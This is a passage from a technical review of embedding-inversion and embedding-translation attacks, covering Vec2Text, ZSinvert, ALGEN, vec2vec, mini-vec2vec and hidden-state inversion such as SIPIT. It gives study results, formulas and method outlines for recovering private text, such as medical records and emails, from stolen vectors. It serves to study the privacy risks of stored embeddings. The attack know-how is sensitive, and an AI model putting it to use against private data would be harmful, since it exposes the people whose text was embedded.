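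ZSinvert still needs the stolen vector and the ability to query the encoder. "Zero-shot" means only that it needs no training for the particular encoder, and skipping that training reduces accuracy. On 32-token web passages, its token F1 was between 50 and 60 for the four encoders, against 99 for Vec2Text in its best setting. Even so, one reconstruction preserved the height of a tree (45 feet) and the cost of removing it ($450), though the wording was quite different from the original.

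These experiments also show why cosine similarity is a poor measure of how accurately text was recovered. For one encoder, the correction step raised token F1, which measures word overlap with the original text, from 23 to 50, while the cosine similarity between the recovered text's embedding and the target embedding fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

A GPT-4 judge found leaks in 82% to 92% of reconstructions of emails from the energy company Enron that had been cut to 32 tokens, even though token F1 was as low as 22. The judge answered yes or no to whether a reconstruction leaked any information about the original, so getting the topic right could be enough for a yes. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the judge would answer yes if given a reconstruction of a different email. The published examples do contain real content, such as a promotion to managing director, but the percentages don't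 measure how many emails had secrets exposed.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) trains a model that starts with every token hidden and fills in all positions together over a few passes, guided by the vector. The attack itself doesn't query the encoder, but someone must first use the encoder to embed about two million training texts. The reported accuracies of 76% to 81% of tokens were measured on the training data, so they don't show how well the attack works on new texts. The best exact-match rate was 13%. Xiao attributes the gap to the lack of feedback from the encoder, which is consistent with what happened when Morris and colleagues stopped re-embedding the guesses.

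### Newer commercial encoders

The original Vec2Text experiments used older encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for two current commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR as a baseline. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a search query. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, with ROUGE-L in brackets.

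| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 (86.1) | 31.6 (75.4) | 14.8 (62.2) |
| General instructions | 24.5 (72.2) | 18.5 (63.6) | 11.1 (56.2) |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 (57.9) | 12.6 (44.0) | 8.1 (54.2) |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 (54.4) | 9.9 (45.7) | 9.0 (41.7) |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 (34.4) | 7.0 (18.9) | 6.0 (20.1) |

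So a thief who obtained OpenAI embeddings of short queries could expect to recover a substantial minority of the queries word for word. The health results may not apply to patient records, because that category contains only instructions selected by keyword, many of which may follow stock patterns such as questions about symptoms. Exact-match rates were lower for the paraphrases than for the originals with all three encoders, which suggests that conventional wording helps the attacker, but Elaasar and Lopes did not isolate the cause.

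The study also included no test without the vector, so it is unclear how much of the high ROUGE-L scores comes from the language model's training on similarly worded instructions. This affects exact matches less, because a model without the vector would rarely produce the right one of 800 different texts. Each inversion model was trained only once, so small differences between encoders may be noise. OpenAI's encoder has the longest vectors of the three and was the easiest to invert, but the encoders differ in too many other ways to attribute this to vector length.

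These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time. In the 2023 tests on ada-002, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery from 15% to 61%. The inversion models were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, and the reproduction showed that such a mismatch can hurt recovery. They were built on T5-base, a small language model by current standards, with 220 million weights.

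### Long documents

The claim that embeddings reveal almost as much as text is weakest for long texts. Encoders such as OpenAI's accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues did not test beyond 128. On news articles of that length, Vec2Text had a token F1 of 52 and a BLEU of 15, compared with 99 and 96 on questions of about 16 tokens. It recovered about half the words, many of them presumably common ones, and little of the original phrasing. ZSinvert's token F1 stayed near 50 from 16 tokens to 128, but two long texts share more common words by chance than two short ones do, so it may still recover less of the specific content from longer texts.

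In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. They connected an encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model than those in Vec2Text, and trained it on 190,654 abstracts. The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals. The published version of Vec2Text reached 0.70, or 0.82 when it decoded each section of an abstract from a separate embedding.

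A decoded text can reach a similarity of 0.87 and still contain many invented details. Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two real trials to get a vector that matched no original text, then had the model write an abstract from it. Two medically trained members of the team compared 50 of these abstracts with real ones and mistook the invented one for the real one 44% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A thief who decodes a long medical document this way may get a convincing text with the right disease and made-up numbers. Re-embedding the text can confirm a perfect reconstruction, but it doesn't show which details of an imperfect one are true.

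Broad attributes of a text survive in its embedding better than the exact wording does. Ondov and colleagues found directions in the embedding space that separate trials on men from trials on women, and trials on children from trials on older adults. When they moved an embedding along one of these directions, the subjects in the decoded abstract changed to match. A simple classifier can therefore probably recover these attributes from the embedding, even where the exact wording is lost.

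Vector size alone doesn't explain why long texts are hard to recover. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes adjusting a single vector until a language model could reproduce a passage of about 200 tokens from it without error. Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, did this reliably, but smaller models often failed. The experiment optimised each vector to store one passage, whereas developers train encoders to place related texts close together. That training does little to preserve word order or exact figures.

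Search systems usually split documents into passages and embed each one separately, so a 50-page report may be stored as hundreds of vectors, each representing a short passage. Inversion works better on short text, so the length of the passages matters more for recovery than the length of the document.

Some newer systems store about a thousand vectors for each page, each covering a small patch of the page's image. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator to redraw pages from these vectors. Text-recognition software run on the redrawn pages recovered 47% of the words on the original pages and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When they used the redrawn pages as search queries, the original page ranked first among 19,252 in 98.4% of cases. With a second encoder, search still found the original 70% of the time,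 but the redrawn pages contained fewer of the right words than the most similar page in the training data did.

### Finding out which encoder made the vectors

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the encoder. An attacker who doesn't can use the length of the vectors to narrow the options. Liu and colleagues narrow them further by embedding 2,000 public pages with each remaining candidate and checking which set of embeddings the stolen vectors most resemble.

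Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, showed that an outsider can sometimes identify a search system's encoder without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends queries to the system and sees only which documents come back, not their ranking. The attacker then runs the same queries on a copy of the document collection with each candidate encoder and rules out those that return a different set. The attack exploits differences between encoders, since even two models that share most of their neighbours will return different documents for some queries.

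Of 7,433 ordinary questions, 1,249 separated the 13 candidate encoders when each query returned three documents, and 4,547 did when each returned five. All 11 meaningless strings tested also separated the encoders. Requiring a minimum similarity for returned documents blocked the meaningless strings, but it also removed many relevant results for some encoders.

The method works only if the true encoder is among the candidates and the documents are public. As tested, it would not work on a company's private files, but it could identify the encoder behind a public help site where users type in private questions. Identifying the encoder is not enough if the attacker can't run it. Of the six inversion methods that Raelijohn and colleagues compare, five need to query the encoder, and the sixth needs some leaked texts and their embeddings.

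## Translating embeddings from one model to another

An attacker who has stolen embeddings but can't run the encoder that produced them may be able to translate them into another encoder's space and decode them there. If the attacker has paired data (vectors from both encoders for the same texts), a standard formula gives the map between the two spaces. Without paired data, the attacker has to work out which vectors correspond using only the arrangement of each set, which is much harder.

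### Fitting a map to paired data

Suppose two encoders each turn a text into a vector of two numbers. A thief has three vectors from the first encoder, knows which texts produced two of them, and has embedded those two texts with the second encoder.

| Text | Stolen vector | Vector in the thief's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A (known) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| B (known) | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| C (unknown) | (5, 5) | ? |

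Assume for now that the two spaces differ only by a rotation or a reflection. Text A alone leaves two possible maps, because a rotation of about 53 degrees carries (5, 0) to (3, 4) and so does a reflection. The rotation would put text B at (−4, 3) and the reflection would put it at (4, −3). B is at (−4, 3), so the map is the rotation:

(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

This maps text C from (5, 5) to (−1, 7). The thief still doesn't know what C is about, but now has a vector for it that works with a decoder built for the second encoder.

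Real encoders never match exactly, so the thief looks for the best fit. Let the rows of a matrix X be the stolen vectors whose texts the thief knows, and the rows of Y be the thief's own vectors for the same texts. A least-squares map is the matrix W that makes the total squared error ‖XW − Y‖² as small as possible. If the thief has enough independent pairs, at least as many as each stolen vector has entries, the solution is

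W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

With fewer pairs, infinitely many maps fit the known texts perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest entries.

A Procrustes map minimises the same error, but W must be a rotation, with reflection allowed. Any matrix splits into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation (again allowing reflections). For XᵀY this is written UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the stretch, and the best rotation leaves the stretch out:

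W = UVᵀ

The two methods give different maps when no rotation fits exactly. If the second encoder had put text B at (−4, 4), a least-squares map would stretch the space to fit A and B exactly and would send C to (−1, 8). A Procrustes map can't stretch the space, so its best angle would leave a small error on both texts. The Procrustes map is better if the discrepancy is noise and worse if the second encoder really stretches that direction. Least squares also has to estimate more numbers, about 590,000 for vectors with 768 entries, while a rotation has about 295,000 degrees of freedom. But least squares can map between vectors of different lengths, such as 1,536 entries and 512.

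Researchers used such maps long before anyone treated them as attacks. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between word vectors from different languages, using a small dictionary as paired data (recounted in Dar, 2025, *mini-vec2vec*). Model stitching applies the same idea inside networks. Researchers use a fitted map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then measure how well the combined network performs. A linear map is often enough for it to perform well.

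Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations in 2022. This method describes each text by its cosine similarities to a fixed list of shared texts, called anchors, instead of fitting a map. If A and B are the anchors in the example above, text C becomes (0.71, 0.71) in both encoders, because a rotation leaves angles unchanged. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) converts these similarities back into ordinary vectors for a second model. In a test on news articles with photographs, it let classifiers trained on one encoder's vectors work on another's, even between text and images. Translation worked better from text encoders than from image encoders. But anchors are paired data, so a thief with no known texts can't use them.

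### How many leaked texts an attacker needs

In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) combined a least-squares map with a decoder, which reconstructs text from its embedding. They trained the decoder using 150,000 public texts and a small open encoder, which required nothing from the victim. They then used up to 1,000 leaked texts and their stolen embeddings to fit a map from the victim's encoder to their own, and decoded 200 other stolen embeddings. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

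| Leaked pairs | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (random vectors given to the decoder) | 7 |
| 1 | About 10 |
| 30 | Over 20 |
| 1,000 | 38 to 46, depending on the victim's encoder |
| No translation needed (the attacker's own encoder) | 54 |

Two OpenAI encoders scored 41 with 1,000 pairs. More pairs helped little, and scores barely changed between 2,000 and 8,000 pairs. The decoder scored only 54 on its own encoder's vectors, so much of the remaining error with 1,000 pairs comes from decoding rather than translation.

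Chen and colleagues describe an attack with one leaked pair as partially successful, but it beats random vectors by only three points. The formula explains why it could hardly do better. With a single pair, x and y, the least-squares map sends every stolen vector s to

(s · x / |x|²) y

which is always a multiple of y. All the translated vectors lie on one line, so they differ from one another by a single number. With 30 pairs they can vary along at most 30 directions, out of the 512 that the attacker's encoder uses. A thief with 30 leaked texts can therefore expect rough topics at best.

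The 1,000-pair results also depend heavily on the kind of text. Chen and colleagues drew the decoder's training texts, the leaked pairs and the hidden texts from the same collection of web pages, which contains a lot of boilerplate. The attack recovered one sentence, a notice about how a business collects TripAdvisor reviews, almost word for word. In another case, it reproduced the template of a travel advertisement but replaced Hermosillo, Mexico, with Las Vegas. It did poorly on the details an attacker would most want. For the OpenAI encoder they tested on this, the overall score for recovering names, places, dates and numbers was 22 out of 100, with 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

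The scores fall as the attacker's texts become less like the hidden ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, retested the attack with leaked pairs from the wrong kind of text. Their result and three from Chen and colleagues can be compared for one encoder, GTR, with 1,000 pairs throughout:

| Decoder trained on | Leaked pairs from | Hidden texts from | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Web pages | Web pages | 38 |
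| Search passages | Search passages | Search passages | 19 |
| Web pages | Search passages | Search passages | 15 |
| Web pages | Web pages | Search passages | 14 |

The score drops most when the collection changes, even when everything still matches. This suggests that the first score is high largely because the web pages are repetitive.

Language also affects how well these attacks work. When Chen and colleagues used a decoder trained on English to attack French embeddings, ROUGE-L was 10 to 13. Some of the reconstructions had the right meaning but were in the wrong language. For example, a French definition of an organic compound came out in English as a chemical compound composed of carbon. ROUGE-L barely reflects this kind of success because it measures matching words. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAGO*, tried to improve such attacks by fitting maps for several languages together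 and requiring related languages to have similar maps. They report gains of 10% to 20%. For French, this was between 0.4 and 2 points of ROUGE-L, on scores of about 10 to 12, so reconstructions across languages are still poor when few texts have leaked.

The earlier *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, by Huang, Tsai and colleagues, also relied on leaked pairs. They trained a surrogate model to imitate the victim's encoder, then built the inversion attack on the surrogate. According to Chen and colleagues, this needs about 8,000 leaked pairs. Raelijohn and colleagues report that the attack scored 22 on ROUGE-L on one collection of OpenAI embeddings, compared with 14 for an attack without a surrogate.

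### Producing pairs on demand

An attacker who can query the encoder doesn't need leaked pairs. The inversion methods in the previous section embed one guess after another. Zero2Text does the same but uses a translation map to reduce the number of queries. A language model proposes ways to continue a partial text, and a local encoder embeds each proposal. The attacker sends only some of the proposals to the victim's encoder, then uses the resulting pairs to fit a map from the local encoder to the victim's. With this map, the attacker estimates how close the remaining proposals are to the stolen vector. Each step adds pairs and improves the map, so later steps need fewer queries.

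The map is a variant of least squares called ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ for large entries:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀF

The rows of E are the local embeddings, the rows of F are the victim's embeddings of the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty keeps the map stable when there are few pairs. Fitting a separate map for each stolen vector also makes the task easier, because the pairs all come from guesses at one text and the map only needs to be accurate near that text.

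Kim and colleagues tested 200 search passages and 200 biomedical texts. For OpenAI's two third-generation encoders, ROUGE-L was 25 to 26 on both collections, so specialised vocabulary made almost no difference. The score was 17 to 23 for two open encoders. ALGEN scored 14 to 16 in the same tests, but they gave it pairs from unrelated web pages, the condition it handles worst. They also limited Vec2Text to 1,000 training pairs, although it was designed for millions. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text fully for the smaller OpenAI encoder and reached a ROUGE-L of 54 on short Wikipedia passages. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker who can train Vec2Text fully will probably recover more with it.

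### Matching shapes without pairs

Without pairs, the thief has two clouds of points and doesn't know which point in one corresponds to which in the other. The thief can work this out from the clouds' shapes only if the shapes are irregular and the irregularities are the same in both models. For example, an equilateral triangle fits onto an identical one in six ways, counting reflections, so there is no way to tell which corners correspond. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5 units long, the triangles fit in only one way, and the corners can be matched.

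The number of possible matchings is a separate problem. Two sets of ten points can be matched in about 3.6 million ways, which a computer can check one by one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment that checked every matching for ten categories of object in vision and language models and matched up to 100% of the categories correctly. Thousands of vectors have too many matchings to check, so practical methods start from a guess and improve it, and they can get stuck on a wrong matching that looks good.

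Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, tested how well two models' embeddings can be aligned using only the shape of each embedding cloud. They trained pairs of identical image classifiers and stitched each pair together with a rotation, which they computed in two ways. The first was a Procrustes fit to 1,024 matched images. The second used no matches and searched for the rotation that best laid one cloud over the other, keeping the best-scoring of 50 attempts.

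| Images | Accuracy with matches | Accuracy without matches |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 34.5% | 31.2% |

The matched examples were almost unnecessary here, but this was an easy case because the two networks had the same design and had encoded the same images. For more complex spaces, such as those of CLIP and of word vectors in two languages, Narayanaswamy and colleagues often still needed some matched examples. They suggest that success is more likely when a space has less symmetry.

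### The vec2vec method

Jha and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the attacker holds vectors u₁, …, uₙ from an unknown encoder and can query only a second one. The attacker wants a function F that maps each uᵢ to approximately the vector that the second encoder would give the same document. The attacker has neither the documents nor those target vectors, so F must be trained on the uᵢ and the second encoder's vectors for different texts. Most earlier matching methods assume that both sets of vectors encode the same items, so that every vector has a true partner in the other set.

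Their translator, vec2vec, is a set of small neural networks. One network for each encoder carries its vectors into a shared space, and another carries them back out, so a translation goes in through one encoder's network and out through the other's. Training imposes three main requirements:

- Distribution matching requires the translated vectors, taken together, to look like real vectors from the target encoder. A second network learns to tell real vectors from translated ones, and the translator trains until the two are hard to distinguish.
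- Cycle consistency requires that a vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- Preservation of pairwise relations requires two translated vectors to be about as similar to each other as the two originals were.

A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 shows why one requirement is not enough. A translator can map its three corners onto those of an identical triangle in six ways. All six satisfy distribution matching, because the translated points occupy the right positions regardless of which corner goes where. All six also satisfy cycle consistency, provided that the reverse translation undoes the forward one. Cycle consistency excludes only translators that lose information, for example by mapping every text to the same point. Only the correct mapping preserves pairwise relations, which here are the distances between corners. If the triangle is equilateral,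 all six mappings meet all three requirements.

Jha and colleagues correctly matched 91% of texts between two encoders, GTE and GTR. The share fell to 0% when they left out any one of cycle consistency, the preservation of pairwise relations, or tuning of the training settings.

"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" presents vec2vec as evidence for what it calls the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge to a universal space, so a translation between them can be learned without matched examples. It goes further than the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, because two models could have similar geometry without anyone knowing how to translate between them. The experiments do not compare weaker encoders with stronger ones, so they do not test whether representations converge as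 models improve.

Successful translation also doesn't show where the similarity comes from. Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained models share structure but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people produce all the data. The first possibility matters most for security because, if it is true, embeddings from an encoder trained in a very different way might be much harder to translate.

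### How accurately vec2vec translates

The main tests used five text encoders with 109 to 278 million weights. E5, GTE and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. Each translator was trained on a million short passages per encoder, taken from separate parts of a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

The clearest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour among the target encoder's real vectors comes from the same text. The table gives the range across 20 ordered pairs of encoders. In 14 of these pairs, the two encoders are built on different networks.

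| Test texts | Candidates | Different networks, translated | Same network, translated | Same network, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

Without translation, the pairs built on different networks matched almost no texts in these tests. The 82% to 100% accuracy in the first row is therefore a strong result, and shows that unpaired translation is possible for text similar to the training data. The results on tweets show that some change of style reduces accuracy only slightly.

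Medical records are much harder to match. For half of the 14 pairs built on different networks, translation identified the right record no more than 13% of the time. The translations still carried some information, since in one typical case the right record had an average rank of 346 out of 8,192, compared with about 4,096 for guessing. That narrows down the kind of record but doesn't identify the patient.

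Translation was mostly unhelpful between encoders that share an underlying network. Their raw vectors already matched almost perfectly on ordinary text, and in four of the six pairs, the medical records matched better without translation. From E5 to GTE, for instance, accuracy was 98% without translation and 60% with it. This is probably because the encoders began from similar pretrained weights and remained similar enough not to need translation.

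Average cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the correct ones ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 on text of the same kind as the training data. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.96, but no figure in the results tables is that high.) A high average does not ensure accurate matching. From Granite to GTE, vec2vec reached 0.87 and matched 95% of texts. Optimal transport, a comparison method that pairs up two sets of points with the least total mismatch, reached 0.85 but matched almost none, even though Jha and colleagues gave it embeddings of the same texts from both encoders. Dar points to a cause, which is that the vectors of a given encoder share a large component that makes up 30% to 70% of their length. A translation that gets only this component right will be fairly similar to every vector in the target space.

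Translation into CLIP's space reached a top-1 accuracy of 35% from Granite, 31% from Stella, 13% from GTR, and about 1% or less from E5 and GTE. Jha and colleagues then searched for images in CLIP's space using caption embeddings translated from Granite. The correct image ranked in the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when they embedded the captions directly with CLIP.

### What the translated vectors reveal

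Jha and colleagues first tried to infer attributes. They embedded a list of possible labels with the target encoder and checked which labels were closest to each translated vector. The attacker needs no labelled examples, but the list must include the correct label.

For the medical records, the list had 2,673 disease descriptions, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten closest descriptions applied to the patient. When the two encoders were built on different networks, attempts succeeded for 9% to 36% of records with translated vectors and 3% to 20% with untranslated vectors. With the correct vectors, made with the target encoder itself, attempts succeeded for 76% to 100%. So translation usually helped, but lost most of the information a perfect translation would have kept.

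Defenders can't use matching accuracy alone to judge how much medical information a translated database would leak. Translation from Granite to GTR identified the right record 60% of the time and a correct disease 19% of the time. Translation from Granite to GTE identified the right record only 8% of the time, but a correct disease 36% of the time.

Embeddings leaked far more when the two encoders shared an underlying network, and did so without translation. When Jha and colleagues compared untranslated Stella vectors with labels embedded by GTE, they identified a correct disease for 98% of records. Translation made the result worse for all six pairs that shared a network. The most serious exposure in these experiments could therefore be achieved without vec2vec, using only a public encoder from the same family.

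The test on tweets shows little about what translation loses, because the method for inferring topics fails on about two thirds or more of tweets even with correct vectors. When the encoders were built on different networks, translated vectors gave the right topic, out of 19, for 24% to 37% of tweets, about the same as the 24% to 34% for correct vectors.

Jha and colleagues also tried to recover text. They translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the Enron collection and passed them to ZSinvert, which can query the target encoder freely. A GPT-4o judge then compared each reconstruction with the original. For some pairs of encoders, it found leaked information in as many as 80% of emails. In a similar test on 50 tweets, the highest figure was 67%. The published examples are vague but related to the originals:

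- An email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a text about employees' complaints to the public, with the company's name garbled as "NROn".
- A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became a text about an upcoming expense statement.

Other reconstructions contained names of people and companies, dates and financial details, so information did leak from vectors whose encoder the attacker could not run. The 80% figure comes from a judge applying the same loose yes-or-no test as in the original ZSinvert experiments, again without a comparison against reconstructions of other emails, so it does not mean that 80% of emails were recovered. With 50 emails, a result of 80% is also compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 89%, and that range does not account for this being the best result of many pairs.

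### What vec2vec requires

Training a translator is slow and unreliable. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starting points for a fixed number of passes through the data. For encoders built on the same network, 14 of the 15 reached at least 80% accuracy, but for unrelated encoders only 3 did. The main results come from the best of several runs. A thief would have to pick the best run without measuring accuracy, which requires paired data. This may be feasible, because Narayanaswamy and colleagues found in their experiments on image classifiers that a high score for overlap between the two clouds was associated with a good alignment, and this score can be computed without pairs.

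The translator also needs tens of thousands of stolen vectors. Its accuracy rose from 81% with 50,000 to 85% with 100,000 and 92% with 500,000, then stopped improving. In every run, the attacker also had a million vectors from the known encoder, which are easy to get.

Translation has been tested less on large encoders. Jha and colleagues translated between GTE and one much larger encoder, Qwen, which has 4 billion weights. Top-1 accuracy among 1,024 candidates was 92% from GTE to Qwen and 88% from Qwen to GTE. This suggests that size alone does not prevent translation, although the training took 20 days. The study did not include any commercial service such as OpenAI's.

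The most important limitation may be that the two sets of training texts matched. In the main experiments, both sets came from the same collection of questions and answers, and the translator used on medical records had also trained on that collection. A thief who has stolen only a hospital's database cannot get question-and-answer vectors from its encoder, and would have to train on the medical vectors alongside whatever public text seemed similar. The published results don't show how well this would work. It could do better than the published test, since the translator would train on medical vectors, or much worse, since the two sets of vectors would have different shapes for reasons unrelated to the encoders.

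### A simpler translator

Dar showed that much of vec2vec's complexity is unnecessary. The method, mini-vec2vec, fits a single linear map in three stages. It first clusters each encoder's vectors and matches clusters between the encoders by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others from the same encoder. It then uses the matched clusters as anchors, as in relative representations, to find each vector from the first encoder an approximate partner in the second, and fits a Procrustes map to these artificial pairs. Finally, it repeatedly translates the vectors, finds better partners for them and refits the map.

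Dar ran this on the same five text encoders and the same collection of questions and answers, using about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, with no texts in common between encoders. Top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates was 96% to 100% for every pair of encoders. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 98% |
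| E5 to GTR | 82% | 96% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 98% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 98% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 96% |

The vec2vec figures come from Jha and colleagues. Dar did not rerun vec2vec, so this work doesn't show whether someone else would get the same results from it. It does confirm, by a different method, that these encoders can be translated without paired data. Three repeated runs gave nearly identical results for each pair of encoders, which removes much of the doubt about instability. One pair, GTR and GTE, needed a different setting to work reliably. When translation between them failed, it still matched about 90% of texts, but a thief with no paired data might not notice the failure.

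A single map close to a rotation was enough to identify nearly every text, so the embeddings of these five encoders have approximately the same shape, which is the strongest kind of similarity. But after Dar removed the component that each encoder's vectors have in common, the average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors was only between 0.49 and 0.71. A translated vector that far off can still be matched correctly if every other candidate is further away. Matching works well when 8,192 texts are all about different things. A hospital's records leave less room for error because many of them describe similar patients in similar phrases, and this may partly explain why vec2vec did so badly on them.

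Dar did not test medical records, emails or tweets, and did not try to infer attributes or recover text from the translated vectors. The method also assumes that both sets of texts come from the same source, so that the same themes form clusters in each. If a database contained only radiology reports and the attacker's texts were general medical articles, many clusters would have no counterpart. However, an attack that took days on a graphics processor and often failed now takes minutes on a laptop with mini-vec2vec, so a thief can repeat it with many different guesses about what the hidden texts are like.

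### When a thief would need to translate

A thief who can identify and run the original encoder doesn't need to translate the embeddings, because inverting them directly has given better results than any translation. Paired translation helps when the thief can't use the encoder but knows some of the embedded texts, for instance because a database mixes private documents with public ones.

Unpaired translation matters most for encoders that outsiders can't run or identify, such as one a company trained itself or one whose vectors it secretly rotates as a defence. Fine-tuning a public encoder on a company's own documents also produces a private encoder, but the results for the BERT family suggest that this offers little protection. Those three encoders came from different developers, yet their vectors were compatible enough to reveal diseases without translation. A lightly fine-tuned copy would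 probably stay even closer to the original.

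## What hidden states and caches reveal, within and across models

As with embeddings, a thief who can run the model that produced the stolen vectors doesn't need a second model. This is often possible for hidden states and KV caches, because many widely used language models are free to download. Leaked hidden states also contain more information than leaked embeddings, since they include a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. Someone with a full layer of these states and the same model's weights can usually recover the prompt word for word, whether or not different models' representations have converged.

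### Different prompts, different hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, any two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token, a property called injectivity. Decoder-only transformers are the models behind most chatbots, and each token in them can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. It isn't obvious that their hidden states preserve the prompt, because a transformer averages vectors together and rescales them, and either step could in principle give two prompts the same result.

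The proof asks which weights could make two prompts collide. Suppose a toy model has a single weight w, and its hidden state is w² for one prompt and 2w for another. The states are equal only if w is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of hitting either value exactly. The full argument has three steps:

1. If a transformer consists of sufficiently smooth functions, its hidden states vary smoothly with its weights. Two such smooth functions are either equal everywhere or equal only on a set of weights with zero volume.
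2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights tells them apart, which rules out "equal everywhere". Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of causing a collision. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability is still zero for all pairs together.
3. A step of gradient descent, the basic training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

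The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. As stated, it does not cover the more elaborate methods, such as Adam, that developers usually use to train large models. A developer could also create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also applies to exact numbers, whereas computers round them.

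Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models, counting any two states less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. For two small models, they also added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

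### From a unique answer to a recovered prompt

A prompt can be hard to find even when it is the only one that could have produced a given hidden state. Similarly, the product of two large primes has only one prime factorisation, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open the problem of efficiently recovering a prompt from its last hidden state alone.

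Recovering the text is much easier for an attacker who has the states at every position of a layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker can run the model on different tokens until one reproduces it. Once the first token is known, the second state depends only on the second token, so the attacker can repeat the search for each token in turn. For a 32-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, a tiny fraction of the number of possible texts. Even if the states are noisy, the right token still gives the closest match as long as the noise in each state is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

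SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on this idea, tries the more likely tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in about two minutes for Mistral and nine for Llama.

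A second study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), obtained lower success rates on ten-token prompts, also using GPT-2 Small. Its standard method recovered 67% of prompts exactly. A longer search that checked more candidates recovered 97.5%, but took about 28 seconds per token. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the published SIPIT code on 100 prompts, it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, so the failures came from their search method and not from missing information.

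Most of their errors involved punctuation and common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose starting vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered more accurately. Vec2Text showed the opposite pattern on clinical notes. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover from hidden states than ordinary prose is, but they did not test this.

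An attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked. A correct token reproduces the leaked state almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves an error that carries over to every later position. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. The first mismatch between hidden states also shows which token is wrong, unlike a mismatch between embeddings.

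Słowikowski and Majewski's method needs a hidden state for every token. They say it applies directly to services that return GPT-style embeddings, but that isn't true if the service returns a single vector per text.

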